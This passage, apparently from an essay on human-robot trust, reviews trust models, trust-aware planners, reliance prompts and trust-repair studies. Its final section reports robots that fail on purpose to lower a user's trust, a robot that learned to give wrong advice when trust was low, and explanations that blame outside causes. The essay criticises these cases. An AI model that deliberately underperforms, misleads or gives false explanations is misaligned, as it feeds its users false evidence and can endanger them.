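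Real weights may be closer to equal than those in the example. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted weights of 3.79 for a success and 4.54 for a failure, a ratio of 1.2 compared with 3 in the example. With the fitted weights and the same starting point, trust would rise to 0.94 after eight successes, fall to 0.83 after a failure, and need 20 more successes to recover. Recovery takes longer despite the milder penalty because trust must return to a higher level. The comparison is loose, since the fitted weights apply to moments within a task and the example's weights apply to whole tasks.

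Unequal weights have an awkward consequence for calibration. If a robot's success rate is r, trust in the model eventually settles at

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

For the home robot's handovers, with r = 0.6, the illustrative weights give 33% and the fitted ones 56%. Only equal weights give 60%, which matches r. If people count failures more heavily than successes, they will undertrust the robot even with unlimited experience. They may have a good reason to weight failures this way, such as the harm a scald does, but then the percentage no longer represents an expected success rate.

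Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with simulated drones that detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model was given the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and its predictions for the rest had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 virtual houses with a drone's advice and got a larger error of 0.127.

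In both experiments, the model fit some people better than others. Most participants adjusted their trust roughly as it predicts. "Oscillators" changed their ratings sharply and often, and "disbelievers" gave low ratings whatever the drone did. In Bhat and colleagues' experiment, disbelievers had expected less of automation beforehand. A robot that applied the average weights to a disbeliever would greatly overestimate their trust.

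People's trust in a robot also depends on what others tell them about it. In an experiment with 15 pairs, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, had each person work with one of two drones and then hear how much their partner trusted the other. Including these second-hand reports in the trust model cut its error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. Similarly, if a household robot drops a mug on one person, others may trust it less after hearing about it.

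The model assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, so it gives old experience as much weight as new. Suppose someone who weighs successes and failures equally has seen 100 handovers at a 60% success rate, and an update then raises the rate to 97.5%. After ten more handovers, the model estimates their trust at about 63%. For the same update, Lee and Moray's equation gave about 84%. A robot that used the wrong model after an update could misjudge its owner's trust by about 20 percentage points.

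### Planning around trust that the robot cannot see

A robot with an estimate of someone's trust can use it to choose its next action. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that treats trust as a hidden state. The robot assigns a probability to each of seven levels of trust and updates them according to whether the person intervenes and whether the robot succeeds. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward over the whole task, accounting for how each action might change the person's trust. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

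The task was to clear a table of three sealed plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for something, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

With these rewards, letting the robot lift the glass is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of success. The threshold is 67% for the can, and any chance of success is enough for a bottle. The planner therefore began with the bottles and left the glass until last. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass, which had the highest reward.

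Among 201 people who watched videos online, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a laboratory experiment with 20 people and a real robot arm, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71%. The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary. The trust-aware teams also earned significantly more reward.

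Average trust ratings, however, did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes have a larger effect on trust, so the comparison robot gained more trust whenever people let it move the glass first. Their model of people's behaviour fitted the data only slightly better when it included trust, even though it had more adjustable parameters. Much of the benefit may have come simply from the robot reaching for the glass after people had seen it work.

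The change in order improved calibration only because the robot was good at lifting everything. Success with three plastic bottles is weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass. If the robot had been bad with glasses, starting with the bottles would have encouraged people to let it pick up a glass it was likely to break. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for trust can't represent different opinions of a robot's different functions.

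### Prompts when someone relies too much

A machine can prompt people to reconsider their behaviour instead of changing its own. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this in an online simulation where people used a drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and checking a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. The screen always showed the drone's current reliability, and participants had learned that manual checks were right about 75% of the time.

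The program classified people as overtrusting the drone if they chose the automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. It then presented one of four cues, depending on their group: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, the message "This choice might not be a good idea", or cartoon eyes on the drone.

| Prompt | Checked themselves in good weather | Checked themselves in the storm | Correct in the storm |
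|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people barely changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the darkened screen and the falling indicator. All four groups with prompts checked significantly more photographs themselves in the storm than they had before it. The written message worked best and significantly improved people's ability to tell potholes from clear road, but the differences in overall accuracy were not significant. People who checked for themselves in the storm were right about 86% of the time, so even the group with the written message would have done better by ignoring the drone altogether.

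These results cover the 116 people who got far enough in the time allowed and leave out another 78 who had flown off course. Okamura and Yamada also inferred trust from people's choices without asking about it separately, so they couldn't tell whether a participant had come to trust the drone less or had just done as the message suggested. A test with false prompts could separate the two, because people who had recalibrated their trust would ignore a warning in good weather.

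The method also requires the machine to detect when it is worse at the task than its user. In this experiment, the researchers controlled the weather and could give the program that information. If a home robot predicts that it will probably drop a mug, putting the mug on the table is safer than prompting its owner to reconsider. Prompts are more useful when the choice belongs to the person, such as whether to turn on automatic steering in fog, but they may become tiresome. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, that predicts how likely someone is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, and uses these predictions to decide when to give one.

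### Apologies, explanations and promises

The evidence is mixed on how a robot can win back its owner's trust after a mistake, such as dropping a cup. Among the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, one found that apologies worked better than denial, another found that promises and explanations worked better than apologies, and two found that apologies had no effect. One study found that trust repair strategies improved people's opinion of a robot's benevolence and integrity, but generally not of its ability.

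Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, found a similar pattern with a four-legged robot. Thirty people built a small wall of foam bricks with the robot's help and sent it to count the bricks left in a store. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. Trust may also recover with time, so isolating the effect of the sad face and apology would require a comparison group whose robot failed and did neither.

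A robot that promises to improve after a failure can lose more trust if it fails again than if it had said nothing, according to an experiment cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026). Research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) indicates that apologies and explanations also become less effective with repetition. Hunt describes an experiment with several failures in which no repair strategy brought trust back to its original level.

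Incomplete recovery may be good for calibration. Suppose the home robot's handovers succeed 60% of the time, and several drops have lowered its owner's trust in them from 90% to 60%. An apology that restored the lost trust would make it less accurate. If the drops had lowered trust to 33%, as in the model with the illustrative weights, raising it to 60% would improve calibration. An experiment that measures only how much trust returned can't distinguish these cases.

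How a robot repairs trust matters as well as how much trust it restores. A robot can play the same apology whether or not anyone has fixed it, so trust that returns because of the apology is unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' test. A true explanation, such as "a knock from below opened the gripper", is more useful because the owner can act on it. Trust based on a promise to be more careful is warranted if the robot has actually changed something, such as how it tests for a supporting hand. The best repair is a fix followed by a run of successful handovers with an empty beaker, since a robot that still had the fault would probably fail some of them.

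Some strategies that preserve or repair trust are plainly unwarranted. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found that long explanations were best at repairing trust after a delivery robot failed, but that denial was best at preventing the loss of trust. Other experiments found that denial could be worse than saying nothing. In a navigation experiment that Hunt cites, the explanation that repaired the most trust blamed outside causes. That is fine if a gust of wind really did push the robot off course, but a manufacturer that chose its robot's explanations by how much trust they saved would end up blaming outside causes even when the robot was at fault.

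Repeated trust repair could lead people to trust an unreliable robot too much. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), the team with an unreliable robot succeeded at only 33.4% of its tasks but reached the highest trust of any scenario, 73.2 out of 100. The most productive team had the lowest trust, 38.2. The simulated robots could keep repairing trust after each failure, which offset the trust lost. This result depends on the simulation's rules, and real people might lose patience with such a robot much sooner.

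### Should a machine steer its user's trust?

Chen and colleagues' planner can also lower trust. They simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would lose 7.8 units on average, so the person ought to step in. The robot reached for the can first to see what the person would do. If they let it carry on, it inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed to pick up the bottles. By the time it reached for the glass, the simulated person was wary enough to intervene. Each bottle was worth only 0.3 units, so failing at all three lost at most 0.9. Over 10,000 runs, this planner averaged −1.36 units, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximise trust. The method works through the robot's actions, which makes it useful for an arm that can't speak.

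Defenders of such planning can point out that robots influence trust whether or not anyone plans it. A robot alarms people if it starts with the wine glass and reassures them if it starts with the bottles. People are also slow to calibrate their trust by themselves, as the pilots in the simulated storm showed. Wischnewski and colleagues favour adaptive methods because these move some of the burden from the user to the machine. And most owners would probably prefer a dropped plastic bottle to broken glass on the kitchen floor.

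The objection to a deliberate failure is that it gives the owner false evidence. The robot can lift bottles, but its owner now believes it can't. The owner may end up trusting it the right amount with glasses, but only by accident, and too little with everything else. Chen and colleagues assume people won't expect the robot to deceive them, which would no longer be true of an owner who found out. That owner couldn't tell a real fault from a staged one, so the robot's record would stop being useful to them. The simulated robot also had to try every object unless the person stopped it. A real one could instead leave the glass where it was, or its maker could fit a warning light.

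A planner can also deceive people without anyone intending it to. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searched buildings for threats and advised a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. The robot's model assumed that someone who distrusted the robot would do the opposite of what it advised. To maximise the mission's reward, the robot learned to recommend the wrong action when trust was low. A real person who followed that advice could walk into danger without the gear.

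Guo, Shi and Yang corrected this by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest early in the mission. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, then worked out how to limit what such a reward costs in performance. Each state gets a score Φ, and moving from state s to state s′ earns the robot an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

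where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. When these extras are added up over N rounds, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving γ^N·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). The designer can therefore cap the loss in task performance by limiting how much the final scores can differ. In a simulated rescue mission, this raised trust at little cost.

A reward for gaining trust would discourage the robot from giving bad advice, but it could also encourage a mediocre robot to seek more trust than it merits. The mathematics works for any reward, so a designer could choose one that is highest when estimated trust equals the robot's measured success rate. That would remove the incentive to inflate trust, but the robot could still reach the target by failing on purpose unless the designer also forbade this.

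Choosing the order of tasks is easier to defend than failing on purpose, because the successes are real. It can still mislead users if performance on the easy tasks is a poor predictor of performance on the hard one. To help its owner judge how well it handles a wine glass, a robot could lift the glass a centimetre above the table and hold it there for a few seconds. If the grip is bad, the glass drops only a centimetre, and the owner knows to carry it themselves.
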